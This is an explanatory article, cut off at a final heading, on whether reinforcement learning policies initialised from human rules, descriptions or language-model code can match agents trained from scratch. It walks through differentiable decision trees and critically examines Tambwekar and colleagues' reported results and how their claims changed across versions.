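# Can human-initialised policies match standard reinforcement learning baselines, and what would a match show about specification and exploration?

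## What is a human-initialised policy, and what is it compared with?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program is called the agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In the textbook form of the method, called training from scratch, the policy starts out random, so the agent has to find every useful action by trial and error. A human-initialised policy starts with behaviour that a person supplies by writing rules, describing a strategy in words or demonstrating the task. Training then changes that behaviour to raise the score. Starting from prior knowledge in this way is called a warm start.

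Human initialisation is appealing because people already know how to drive to an address or open a locked door, while an agent that starts from nothing may take millions of attempts to learn what anyone could have told it. It is less clear whether an agent given this knowledge is any better off once training is over.

### A small driving task

The Farama Foundation's *Taxi* is a small practice task from a widely used software library. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid to pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and take them to another. The state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment. It consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the four marked squares or inside the taxi) and the destination, which makes 500 combinations. The six actions are moving north, south, east or west, picking up the passenger and dropping them off. An episode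 is one attempt at the task, ending with a delivery or after 200 steps.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most algorithms repeat, in which the agent observes the state, takes an action, and then observes the new state and a reward. The reward is always a single number. In Taxi it is −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and +20 for a delivery. A taxi that delivers its passenger in 13 actions scores 8, which is 12 steps at −1 plus 20 for the delivery. A taxi that acts at random tries to pick up or drop off a third of the time, nearly always illegally. It loses about 4 points a step and, if it never delivers, finishes near −800.

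Training has to get the agent from the second kind of policy to the first. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent seeks the policy π with the highest value of

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

which is the total reward R that it can expect, on average, over the states s and actions a of an episode that begins in state s₀.

The reward doesn't specify how to earn the 20 points. The agent can learn that dropping the passenger at the right square is rewarded only by doing it, which requires reaching the passenger, picking the passenger up and crossing the grid, losing a point at each step. Exploration is trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find rewarding behaviour. In Taxi, the grid is so small that the agent can find the reward by chance, but chance is not enough when a task needs a longer chain of actions. Kadkol and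 Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, trained an ordinary agent on a grid task in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and collect a box from the next room. The agent received no reward until it collected the box, and its score stayed near zero throughout.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for improving a policy from experience. Silva and Gombolay (2021) used it to train every agent in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, an early test of human-written policies. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. Once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction, often a fifth, the objective no longer rewards moving it further in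 that update, so the policy changes in short steps. A human-initialised agent therefore stays close to the human behaviour in its first updates, but it can move far from it over many updates.

Each run also uses random numbers to set up the network and pick among actions. The seed is the number that determines these random numbers. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different scores, so researchers average over several seeds, usually three to five in the work discussed here.

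### Specifying behaviour and specifying success

A person can give the taxi knowledge in two ways. In policy specification, the person instructs the taxi how to behave: "Drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, drop off." In reward specification, the person defines success without instructing the taxi how to reach it: "Twenty points for a delivery, minus one for each step."

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) reported in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* that policies initialised by people could match standard agents. In their method, a person first specifies a policy, and reinforcement learning then improves it against a reward that the user defines. The reward is still necessary because the learning algorithm, PPO, can rank behaviours only by the reward they earn. Without it, the agent would keep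 following the person's initial policy, including any mistakes.

The agent trained from scratch also relies on human knowledge. People chose Taxi's rewards and decided to describe the state by the passenger's location instead of by a camera image. The comparison is therefore between an agent that receives both behaviour and a reward from people and an agent that receives only the reward.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Taxi's penalty for an illegal pick-up is in effect a hint about how to drive, expressed as a score. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) goes further. Its reward function deducts 50 points when the robot acts out of order, such as by verifying a detail the user has not yet given, but awards only 2 for finishing the task. The same project also moves some of the specification out of the reward. Its agent starts by imitation, partly because,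 according to the researchers, this reduces the need to write complex human behaviour into the reward. Without imitation, the agent did not reach the imitating agent's starting level in 10,000 episodes of training. It seems that a person who specifies more of the behaviour can use a simpler reward.

Language models can now write either kind of specification, but they supply a policy only when they write the behaviour itself. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that do this from systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour.

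### Where the starting behaviour comes from

Hand-written rules are the most direct source of a human-initialised policy. Silva and Gombolay asked people for a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and built the agent's network from it. In one of their examples, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and move right otherwise. A person can write this rule without having to balance the pole. In their user study, 15 people, mostly computer science students, built such trees from a menu of ready-made checks and actions.

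Describing a strategy in words is easier for the person. Tambwekar and colleagues had crowd workers describe a strategy in ordinary English, and trained a network to translate the text into a decision tree.

Demonstrations suit skills that people have but cannot easily explain. A person performs the task while the computer records each state and the action taken in it. Behaviour cloning then uses supervised learning to train a policy to choose the recorded action in each recorded state. For the taxi, a person might steer a hundred trips from a keyboard. Kadkol and Wong point out that the method is costly because an expert usually has to operate the system. Even expert recordings contain failures, near misses and inconsistent choices.

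The newest source is a language model, which has learned from human writing and can produce the starting behaviour when asked. Kadkol and Wong gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the manual of a small rule language and a description of the task, sometimes with a strategy described in words, and it wrote a working program of rules. They watched the program run and described its faults in plain English. The easiest task needed no correction, and the longest needed about six rounds. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) had a Qwen model choose the actions directly for the first ten episodes instead of writing a program. They trained a small conventional agent on those episodes before the agent began to practise for itself.

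When a language model writes the policy, the human contribution is indirect, and it may be that no one has thought about the particular task. *HuGo* (2026), a system in which a language model writes control code for humanoid robots, runs without human intervention, takes a few hours and costs around ten dollars. It would be odd to call such a policy human-written, but the knowledge in it comes largely from things people wrote. The label "human-initialised" fits only loosely, because the human effort is in the model's training data rather than in work by the person who has the task.

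Kadkol and Wong tested another borderline case, a warm start that gives the agent an estimate of how promising each state is but no preferred actions. The agent starts with human-derived knowledge but still behaves like a novice at first.

### The comparison

The usual experiment trains two agents, one starting from a human-initialised policy and the other from a random one, and compares them after training. Both should have the same task, reward and amount of practice. Comparing the person's policy before training with a trained agent would instead test whether the person already plays as well as the machine.

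*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) comes close to the ideal design. It trains a small language model with reinforcement learning in three runs of 300 steps each, which differ only in the starting model: the base model, a version first trained to copy a stronger model's solutions, and a version first trained on written critiques. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so a baseline without a warm start is not always trained from scratch.

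Other experiments change more than the starting policy. In Kadkol and Wong's set-up, the warm-started agent keeps consulting the rules during training, for a quarter of its actions at first and one in forty later, so any advantage is the combined effect of the start and the continuing advice. The network's architecture can also confound the result. The human-started agents in Silva and Gombolay's and Tambwekar and colleagues' experiments are trees, while a standard agent is an ordinary neural network. Both teams therefore also trained a tree with random rules, to separate the person's contribution from the effect of the tree structure.

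The experiment should also include the untrained human policy as a comparison. Kadkol and Wong took a good set of rules for the key-and-box task and replaced one step at a time with random actions. When they replaced the key pick-up, the rules alone scored about 0.88 and the trained agent about 0.9. When they replaced the search for the box, the rules alone scored roughly 0.2, and the trained agent reached a score similar to that in the first case only near the end of training. The ordinary agent scored near zero in both cases, so the two results look much alike when compared with that baseline alone. Comparing them with the untrained rules shows that training added almost nothing to the final score in the first case and most of it in the second.

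Some recent work makes the comparison that the usual design leaves out. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent read the source code of a simulated environment and write a policy as a program, with no reinforcement learning on the task. The programs beat the corresponding standard agents in 15 of 16 online tasks, but did worse than established methods when simulated walking and running had to be learned from recorded data. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave a language model the reward function and had it write and revise policies. The model's policies equalled or beat the best of several standard algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, but fell behind where they had to set the torque at each joint of a simulated body. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison with training from scratch "intentionally asymmetric",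 since the language model brings everything it learned from pretraining. In most cases across this work, the model revised its programs after seeing how they performed. The results bear on whether prior knowledge can replace reinforcement learning, which is a separate question from whether its effect remains after reinforcement learning.

### What can be equal, and what equality would mean

Two agents can match on one measure and differ widely on another. The score before training measures how good the human-supplied behaviour was, and the final score measures how well the agent performs after training. A third measure is the speed of learning, which researchers often express as the number of steps in the environment before the agent first reaches a target. Zhang and colleagues set the target at 80 per cent success on a task with a locked door, and report 1,789 steps for their written program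 against 400,000 for DreamerV3, a strong learning agent. These figures depend on which steps are counted. Zhang and colleagues include failed attempts and discarded versions of the program. If a count left out the steps spent on recording demonstrations, the warm start would look faster than it was.

The remaining quantity to compare is human effort, which is the hardest to measure on a common scale. Silva and Gombolay's participants needed about 45 minutes for the whole session. Training from scratch also takes human effort, because someone has to choose the algorithm, network and settings. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill cite this burden as one reason to look for an alternative.

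The results of Duong and colleagues show that two agents can tie on final score but need very different amounts of experience. In four of their six tasks, the warm-started agent and the ordinary one both learned the best possible policy. Yet across the tasks, the ordinary agent needed between two and ten times as much experience.

Suppose two taxis finish training at 8 points a trip, one initialised from a person's instructions and the other at random. Their equal scores are consistent with three explanations. The instructions may have been valuable because they brought the first taxi to that level sooner or more reliably. They may have been redundant, if the reward and some exploration would have taught the same route with little extra training. Or they may have been lost, if training overwrote them and the taxi then found the route for itself. This last explanation is plausible because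 when Kadkol and Wong had agents copy the spoiled rules directly, most of them started well, sank to near zero between half a million and a million steps, and then improved again.

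## How does a person's description become a policy that can be trained?

A rule such as "if the cart is right of centre, move left" is easy to run as a program but hard to train. PPO works by estimating which small changes to a policy's parameters would help, and an ordinary if-then rule doesn't provide that information. Moving the threshold slightly leaves the action unchanged in almost every state and reverses it in the few states between the old threshold and the new one.

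A differentiable decision tree solves the problem by answering each yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly. Suárez and Lutsko introduced such trees in 1999 to classify data and predict quantities. Silva and Gombolay adapted them to reinforcement learning.

### From a rule to numbers

Each question in the tree becomes a node that computes

D = σ(α(w·x − c)).

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the state, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and c is a threshold. The product w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so D measures how close the answer is to "yes". The scaling number α sets how sharply D changes between "no" and "yes".

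In Silva and Gombolay's cart-pole example, the state consists of the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's velocity. The rule about the centre uses only the position, and the centre is at 0, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0] and c = 0. The tree ends in two leaves, which hold a weight for each action: [1, 0] for moving left and [0, 1] for moving right. If the state is [2, 1, 0, 3] and α is 1, then D = σ(2) = 0.88, and the output is

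0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12].

The agent moves left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12.

This example leaves out a further step in Silva and Gombolay's description of the method, which passes the sum through a softmax, a function that raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. With the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.68 and 0.32. Silva's code for the project ends in a softmax, so the agents in the experiments probably began with the looser version of their rules.

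The difference grows with the number of actions. If a leaf gives one action a weight of 1 and the others 0, the softmax can't raise that action's probability above 0.73 when there are two actions, however clear the answer to the question. With the StarCraft agent's 44 actions, the limit would be about 0.06. The code partly compensates for this, at least for the randomly initialised tree, which chooses only among its three most probable actions in tasks with more than ten inputs. The softmax is still useful because training can push leaf weights below 0 or above 1, and the softmax turns them into valid probabilities. Training can also make an action more probable by raising its weight.

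Larger trees multiply the answers along each path. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, a longer account of their language project, work through a tree with three questions. In their example state, the top question gets a "yes" of 0.27. The question on its "yes" side gets 0.52, and the one on its "no" side gets 0.33. The four leaves therefore receive these shares:

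- yes, yes: 0.27 × 0.52 = 0.14
- yes, no: 0.27 × 0.48 = 0.13
- no, yes: 0.73 × 0.33 = 0.24
- no, no: 0.73 × 0.67 = 0.49

Two of the leaves, with shares of 0.13 and 0.49, lead to the same action, so that action gets a probability of 0.62 and the other gets 0.38. Every leaf contributes to every decision, so a small change anywhere in the tree shifts the probabilities slightly, and PPO can calculate which changes would have raised the reward.

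Training can change all ten numbers in the cart-pole tree with one question: four input weights, a threshold, four leaf weights and α. A node that starts by testing only the cart's position can gain some weight on the pole's angle, so that it tests a combination of the two that the person did not describe.

PPO also needs a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Silva and Gombolay ask people only for actions, not judgements of how promising a state is, so they start the critic as a copy of the policy tree. The critic therefore has to learn to predict reward from experience, even though the policy starts with a person's idea of what to do.

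### How firmly the agent follows the rules

The scaling number α controls how much the agent explores at the start. The table gives the output for moving left in the cart-pole example, before any softmax.

| Cart's position | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 right of centre | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 2 right of centre | 0.50 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

At α = 0, the agent ignores the rule and chooses between two options with equal probability. As α grows, the tree approaches an ordinary decision tree that always gives the same action in the same state. Silva and Gombolay start α at 1 and let training adjust it.

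The table also shows that the agent follows the rule loosely near the threshold and more firmly far from it. That seems reasonable for a cart, where the rule matters less near the centre, but the effect depends on the units of measurement. Recording the position in units a hundred times smaller would be equivalent to multiplying α by 100, so the agent would explore much less under the same rule.

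A firm rule is also harder for training to adjust. The effect of a small change in the threshold is proportional to αD(1 − D). For a cart 2 units from the centre, this is about 0.1 when α is 1 but less than 0.001 when α is 5. Training can still change the action stored in the leaf, but it gets little information about where the threshold should be.

Tambwekar and colleagues use a very large α to turn a trained tree back into rules a person can read. They keep only the most heavily weighted input in each question, rescale the threshold to match, and keep only the preferred action in each leaf. In their example, a question with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 on two inputs becomes a question about the first input alone. They cite earlier work in which this did not reduce performance, but the conversion can discard something useful that the tree learned in training.

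### Letting the tree grow

A person's tree may be too small to represent a good policy. Starting with a larger tree doesn't always help, since Silva and Gombolay found that in StarCraft a policy with too many nodes often seemed to degrade quickly. They suspect that small changes to many parameters added up to a large change in behaviour.

Dynamic growth keeps two copies of the policy, the person's tree and a deeper version that replaces each original leaf with a randomly weighted question and two random leaves. Only the person's tree chooses actions, so the random additions don't disturb the agent's behaviour. After each episode, training updates both copies on the same experience.

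The agent then compares the leaves by their entropy H, a measure of how evenly a leaf spreads its weight over the actions. For two actions, [0.5, 0.5] has the highest possible entropy and [1, 0] has none. The agent replaces a leaf with the deeper version if

H(old leaf) > H(new leaf 1) + H(new leaf 2) + ε,

where ε is a safety margin that Silva and Gombolay set at 0.1.

In Silva and Gombolay's example, training has left the old leaf at [0.5, 0.5], so it favours neither action. The deeper copy has learned a question that leads to [0.9, 0.1] on one side and [0.1, 0.9] on the other. They present this as a case where the tree should grow, but it narrowly fails their own test, which requires the old leaf's entropy to exceed the new leaves' combined entropy by a margin of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the old leaf's entropy is 0.69, and the new leaves' total is 0.65, or 0.75 with the margin. New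 leaves of [0.92, 0.08] and [0.08, 0.92] would have passed.

A leaf that still holds the person's original [1, 0] has zero entropy, so under the formula the agent can never replace it. The tree can grow only where training has already weakened the person's advice. Because the formula compares decisiveness and not reward, the quality of a new branch depends on the training that made it decisive.

### From sentences to a tree

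To build a tree, a person has to think in nested conditions. Tambwekar and colleagues let people write ordinary sentences instead, so the translator had to be trained on examples.

The 400 examples came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Half were for a driving task called Taxi, which differs from the grid task described earlier. The driver can look for passengers in a city, which always has passengers but may have traffic, or in a village, which has no traffic but may require a wait. The other half were for Highway, in which a car on a three-lane road has to drive fast without hitting other cars.

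The workers never tried either task. They saw pictures and a description, then dragged questions and actions from a list into a blank tree with four levels and fifteen boxes. Afterwards they described their tree in their own words, averaging about 80 words for Taxi and 90 for Highway. The researchers kept only descriptions that matched the tree and made reworded copies of them by replacing words with synonyms and by translating the text into another language and back. This gave them almost 1,000 examples for each task.

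The translator, HAN2Tree, has an encoder that reads the description and a decoder that builds the tree. The encoder is a hierarchical attention network, which works on words and then on sentences. For word t of sentence i, it computes a list of numbers h_it that represents the word in its context. It then gives the word a weight,

a_it = exp(h_it·W) / Σ_j exp(h_ij·W),

where W is a learned list of numbers that determines which words matter. The weights in a sentence add up to 1, so "village" can count for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. The weighted sum of the words represents the sentence, and a weighted sum of the sentences, computed in the same way, represents the whole description.

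The decoder uses this summary to predict the top entry of the tree. If that entry is a question, the decoder adds a "yes" branch and a "no" branch and predicts the next entry for each. It reweights the sentences at every step, so each branch can draw on the sentences that describe it. It stops when every branch has ended or the tree has reached its maximum depth.

HAN2Tree reproduced the worker's entire tree in 86.3 per cent of cases for Taxi and 80.4 per cent for Highway. A simpler encoder with the same kind of decoder reached 86.0 and 80.1 per cent, so encoding the text at two levels made little difference on these data.

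The scores probably overstate how well the translator would handle an ordinary user's description. The workers had just built a tree when they wrote their descriptions, so their sentences tended to follow its structure, as Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also split the examples into training and validation sets after adding the reworded copies. Unless they kept all versions of a description in the same set, they tested the translator partly on paraphrases of text it had seen in training.

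The score also gives every mistake the same weight. In one wrong translation, the action "Drive to the City" became a small subtree that checked the waiting time before driving, which is still a sensible policy. But a wrong question at the top of the tree could change the agent's behaviour in every state.

A lookup then turns the translated tree into a trainable policy. Each entry in the tree is a predicate, a fixed phrase for a question or an action, and the researchers have already assigned weights and a threshold to each question. For example, a question about whether the wait in the village exceeds a certain time would have a weight of 1 on the waiting time and that limit as its threshold. PPO can then train the tree directly.

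### What the researchers supply

The translator can use only the predicates in its dictionary, 20 for each task, while the workers' descriptions contain more than 1,100 different words. The researchers who wrote the dictionary chose which features of the situation the predicates test, set the thresholds and decided what counts as a single action. When a worker writes "if the wait is long", the researchers' threshold determines how long the wait must be. Driving to the city is one action, so neither the worker nor the agent has to work out a route.

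Silva and Gombolay's user study shows how much a ready-made menu can contribute. Participants wrote rules for two drones that had to follow two wildfires by moving north, south, east or west. Before seeing the menu, one participant wrote that the drone closest to the first fire should "go to the first fire", which isn't an available action. Another suggested flying in one direction, checking whether the distance was shrinking, and changing course if it wasn't. A tree can't carry out that plan because it receives only the current state and doesn't store the earlier distance. The menu removed the difficulty by offering checks such as "If Fire 1 is to my west". After using it, participants described rules such as moving the drone north if the fire was to the north.

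The researchers' help complicates the comparison with a randomly initialised tree. That tree has the same inputs and actions, so it shares some of the researchers' knowledge, but it starts with random questions, while the tree built from a worker's description starts with questions the researchers wrote. If the described tree does better, the reason could be the worker's strategy or the quality of the available questions. Tambwekar and colleagues could have separated the two by also training trees assembled at random from the dictionary, but they did not.

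The approach also requires inputs that people can name. Silva and Gombolay left raw inputs (such as camera images) and continuous actions (such as steering angles) to future work.

### Earlier methods and language models

Writing rules into a neural network is a much older idea than these trees. Silva and Gombolay place their work in a line of research on knowledge-based neural networks that includes a 1994 paper by Towell and Shavlik. Towell and Shavlik's method turned logical rules into the connections and weights of a network, then refined them by training on examples. In 1996, Maclin and Shavlik applied the idea to reinforcement learning with an agent that could take advice from a human observer, add it to its network and continue learning. DJINN, a related method published by Humbird, Peterson and McClarren in 2018, uses a decision tree to lay out a network. However, it learns the tree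 from data and copies only the structure, so the network must still learn the rules during training.

Other work went in the opposite direction, from a trained network to readable rules. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) gives two examples from 2018: PIRL, which uses a neural network to guide its search for a program, and VIPER, which extracts a decision tree that can be formally checked. In newer systems, a language model proposes the program.

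The closest recent counterpart to Silva and Gombolay's method comes from Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. He gives a language model a description of the task, and it writes every weight of a small neural network. The network uses the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which can express an exact rule. If an input f and a threshold c are whole numbers, then

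relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 when f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. The expression relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) combines two such tests, g₁ and g₂, and equals 1 only if both are true. A large weight from this result to one of the actions completes the rule. A differentiable tree approaches such sharp rules only when α is very large.

Gross then uses a program called Storm to compute the probability that the policy meets a stated requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model edits the network's weights, without gradient training. In 18 runs on three small environments, every policy reached the best possible probability before any correction. However, the language model had the complete code of each environment, far more information than Tambwekar and colleagues' workers had.

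One of Gross's further runs illustrates the problem with judging a policy by its share of correct entries. The language model edited a network until the network chose the best action in 98.4 per cent of the recorded states, but the edits broke a safety requirement that the policy had met before. After one round of feedback from Storm, the policy met the requirement again.

Most of the other recent systems have the language model write ordinary code. PPO generally can't improve such a program the way it improves a differentiable tree, so the language model usually revises the code instead. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) does this for Atari games. It records what the program did, uses the record to locate the failure and asks the language model for a correction. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill also let the language model revise the whole program, and contrast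 this with an earlier method in which it could only set the values of a few parameters that people had selected.

*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that language models are inefficient at finding precise numbers by revising a program's text, and that this often leads to worse controllers. Its method uses the language model to write the program's structure and numerical optimisation to tune the values.

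In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes features, which are useful quantities computed from the state, and a random search finds the numbers that turn those features into actions. The language model does much of what Tambwekar and colleagues did when they wrote their dictionary, and the search replaces the worker in deciding what to do.

Even when a language model writes the entire policy, people have to tell it what the policy can observe and do. In *HuGo*, the language model decides where a humanoid robot should stand, where it should reach and when it should begin the next stage of a task. The model receives descriptions of the observations and of the commands accepted by a separate low-level policy, which carries out the movements.

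## What did the study that reported a match find?

Tambwekar and colleagues compared an agent that started from a person's description with two that did not, a randomly initialised tree and an ordinary neural network, on two simulated driving tasks. The agent with the description scored highest on both tasks. It beat the tree by a small margin on both, and the neural network by a small margin on one and a very large margin on the other.

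### The tasks and the agents

In Taxi, the driver collects a passenger from a city or a village and takes them to an airport. The state is the taxi's location, the traffic towards the city and the waiting time in the village. The actions are driving to one of the three places and waiting for a passenger. One sentence can express a sensible strategy, such as going to the city unless traffic is heavy.

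In Highway, the car has to keep reacting to the traffic around it. The state is sixteen numbers that give the position and velocity of the four nearest cars in two directions. The car gains reward for travelling fast and safely, and loses it for crashing. The paper doesn't state how many points a crash or a delivery is worth, so it is hard to tell how much better a taxi drives when it scores 8.8 rather than 8.2.

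Tambwekar and colleagues used PPO to train three kinds of agent:

- The language tree is a differentiable decision tree that their translator built from a worker's description.
- The random tree has eight leaves and starts with random rules. It is as large as the largest tree a worker could build, since the fifteen boxes on the workers' form have room for seven questions and eight actions.
- The network is an ordinary neural network with three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the layer before it.

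The researchers expected that descriptions from non-experts would not hinder learning, and that training could bring the described policies at least to the level of agents that had no description.

The study measured performance by the rolling reward, which is the average reward over 100 consecutive episodes. The initial score is the average over the first 100 episodes, and the best score is the highest such average during training. PPO may already have changed the person's policy during the first 100 episodes, so the initial score doesn't measure that policy alone. The best score can also be higher than the final score, since an agent that averaged 10 for a while and then fell to 5 would still have a best score of 10.

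### How much of the lead came from the person

The table gives each score with its standard error, an estimate of how much the score would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

| Agent | Taxi, initial | Taxi, best | Highway, initial | Highway, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tree | 4.04 ± 0.32 | 8.79 ± 0.17 | −1.28 ± 0.27 | 10.00 ± 0.41 |
| Random tree | 3.45 ± 0.28 | 8.26 ± 0.12 | −1.49 ± 0.18 | 9.81 ± 0.43 |
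| Network | 0.80 ± 0.43 | 8.22 ± 0.04 | −3.79 ± 0.03 | −0.36 ± 0.30 |

The random tree's scores divide the language tree's lead over the network into two parts:

language tree − network = (random tree − network) + (language tree − random tree).

The first bracket is the part that comes with the tree structure, and the second is the part that the human start adds.

| Score | Total lead over the network | Tree structure | Human start |
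|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, initial | 3.24 | 2.65 | 0.59 |
| Taxi, best | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Highway, initial | 2.51 | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| Highway, best | 10.36 | 10.17 | 0.19 |

In Highway, about 98 per cent of the language tree's lead over the network in best score comes with the tree structure. The human start adds 0.19 points over a tree with random rules, which is less than half the standard error of either tree. Comparing the language tree only with the network would have greatly overstated the value of the description.

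In Taxi, the human start accounts for nearly all of the lead, but the lead is only 0.57 points. The network started far behind both trees and almost caught up with the random one. All three agents may have been close to the highest possible score. If so, no starting policy could have shown much of an advantage at the end of training. The paper doesn't give the highest possible score, so this is a guess.

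The human part of the lead hardly changed during training, going from 0.59 to 0.53 in Taxi and from 0.21 to 0.19 in Highway, because both trees improved by almost the same amount. The description may have provided a small head start that persisted through training without growing. But the differences in Highway are well within the noise, and the researchers' choice of which language trees to report could also have produced a steady gap.

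### Why the network did so badly in Highway

Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that the random tree beat the network because of a helpful inductive bias, meaning that the tree's form suits the task before any learning. Earlier work by Silva et al. (2020), *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning*, gives this some support. They reported that differentiable trees matched or outperformed a neural network on every task they tried.

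The 10.17 points may also include effects mostly unrelated to trees. The network improved by only 3.43 points in Highway and never reached a positive average, so it might have needed more training or different settings. The way the agents choose actions could also have helped the random tree. The three-action limit on random trees in Silva's earlier code would apply in Highway, which has sixteen inputs. If the team reused this code, the narrower choice of actions would account for part of the structure's apparent effect.

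### Why the human start was weak in Highway

The language tree started Highway with an average score of −1.28, only slightly above that of a tree with random rules. Training then added more than 11 points, so the agent seems to have learned most of its highway driving from the reward.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that translation errors made the starting policies worse, because the language tree's initial lead over the random tree was about 0.6 in Taxi but 0.2 in Highway, where the translator was less accurate. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The two tasks have different rewards, so a lead of 0.2 in Highway isn't necessarily smaller in any useful sense than a lead of 0.6 in Taxi.

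The workers' own strategies could also have been poor, since none of them had tried the task. The researchers' thresholds for each question might have been wrong for the situations that matter, or the soft tree might have followed good rules too loosely. Training more agents from the workers' hand-built trees would have helped separate these explanations. If those agents had also started near −1.3, the translator could not have been the main problem.

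### Which descriptions the scores represent

The language tree's scores are averages over the best five of 10 to 15 trees. Tambwekar and colleagues don't describe a similar selection for the random tree or the network. Some runs do better than others by luck, so averaging only the best results raises the score even when all the trees are equally good. Part of the language tree's lead could therefore come from the selection.

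The selection also changes what the scores measure. A person who writes one description gets one tree, which may not be among the best. They could write a dozen descriptions and keep the tree that does best after training, but this would mean training a dozen agents, and the table doesn't count that extra training.

The paper also doesn't make clear what kind of average the table reports. The caption calls the scores medians, while the text describes the language tree's scores as averages across the five trees. Both could be correct if the researchers took the median over each tree's runs and then averaged the five medians, but the paper doesn't say whether they did. The difference matters to a user who can train only once, because a median may not reflect a failed run. Five runs that score 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0 have a median of 10 and a mean of 8.

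According to the paper's abstract, the method also avoids additional exploration. Readers can't check this from the published scores, which don't show how many episodes each agent needed to reach a given level of performance. Duong and colleagues found that agents with equal final scores had needed very different amounts of experience, so the language tree may have reduced the experience needed by a lot or not at all.

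### How the claim changed between versions

The paper first appeared in January 2021, and its claim became more cautious in later versions. The table compares the three versions and gives the translation accuracies for the two tasks.

| Version | Claim in the abstract | Translation accuracy | Descriptions behind the language score | Leaves in the random tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Policies "significantly outperform" baselines (p < 0.001) | 95.93% and 97.49% | Ten chosen at random, all averaged | 16 |
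| October 2021 | Policies "successfully warm-start RL" | 86.96% and 80.66% | Best one of 15 to 25 | 8 |
| Final | Policies "can match" baselines | 86.30% and 80.38% | Best five of 10 to 15 | 8 |

The p-value in the first version is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the agents were equally good. A value below 0.001 is strong evidence of some difference, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter. The two later versions include no significance test for the rewards.

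The later papers are worded less consistently than their abstracts suggest. In the October 2021 version, Tambwekar and colleagues still wrote in the introduction that their policies significantly outperform baselines on both tasks, but in the conclusion they wrote "outperforms or matches". In the final version, they used "outperforms or matches" in both places. However, they introduced the results as showing that language can help policies outperform the baselines, then ended the same section by saying that the method matched earlier work.

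The language tree comes first in every column of the final table, so "outperforms or matches" fairly describes the order of the scores. The phrase is incomplete as a claim about equal performance, because Tambwekar and colleagues don't say how close two scores must be to count as a match. In Highway, only the random tree can count as a match, since the network's best score is more than 10 points below the language tree's.

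The network's results changed the most between the first and final versions. In the first version, Tambwekar and colleagues trained the agents in five runs, each lasting 5,000 episodes in Taxi and 2,000 in Highway. The median scores in Taxi were 7.225 for the language tree, 6.57 for the random tree and 1.57 for the network. In the final version, the network's best score is 8.22, a gain of 6.65 points, while each tree gained less than 2. The final version doesn't explain the network's increase.

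In the first version, Taxi looked much as Highway does in the final one. The language tree led the network by about 5.66 points, and 5.00 of these came with the tree structure. By the final version, the structure's share of the Taxi lead had fallen to 0.04 because the network's results had changed. This is a good reason to be careful with the 10.17 points in Highway. The trees may suit Highway much better, but a single weak baseline can't establish that.

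The human part of the Taxi lead was more stable, at about 0.66 points in the first version and 0.53 in the final one. This is the best evidence in the study that the descriptions were useful. The first version averaged all ten descriptions, so choosing the best trees can't explain the lead there. But the random tree had twice as many leaves in that version, which may have affected how well it learned. The evidence suggests a small benefit from the descriptions in Taxi but doesn't isolate it cleanly.

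The lower translation accuracy also affects the later results, because the agents in the reinforcement learning experiment start from the translator's version of a person's strategy, which is not always the strategy the person had in mind. In the final version, about one in seven Taxi descriptions and one in five Highway descriptions produced a tree that differed somewhere from the worker's own. Tambwekar and colleagues obtained these figures by cross-validation. They divided the examples into five parts, trained the translator on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

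### What a readable policy adds

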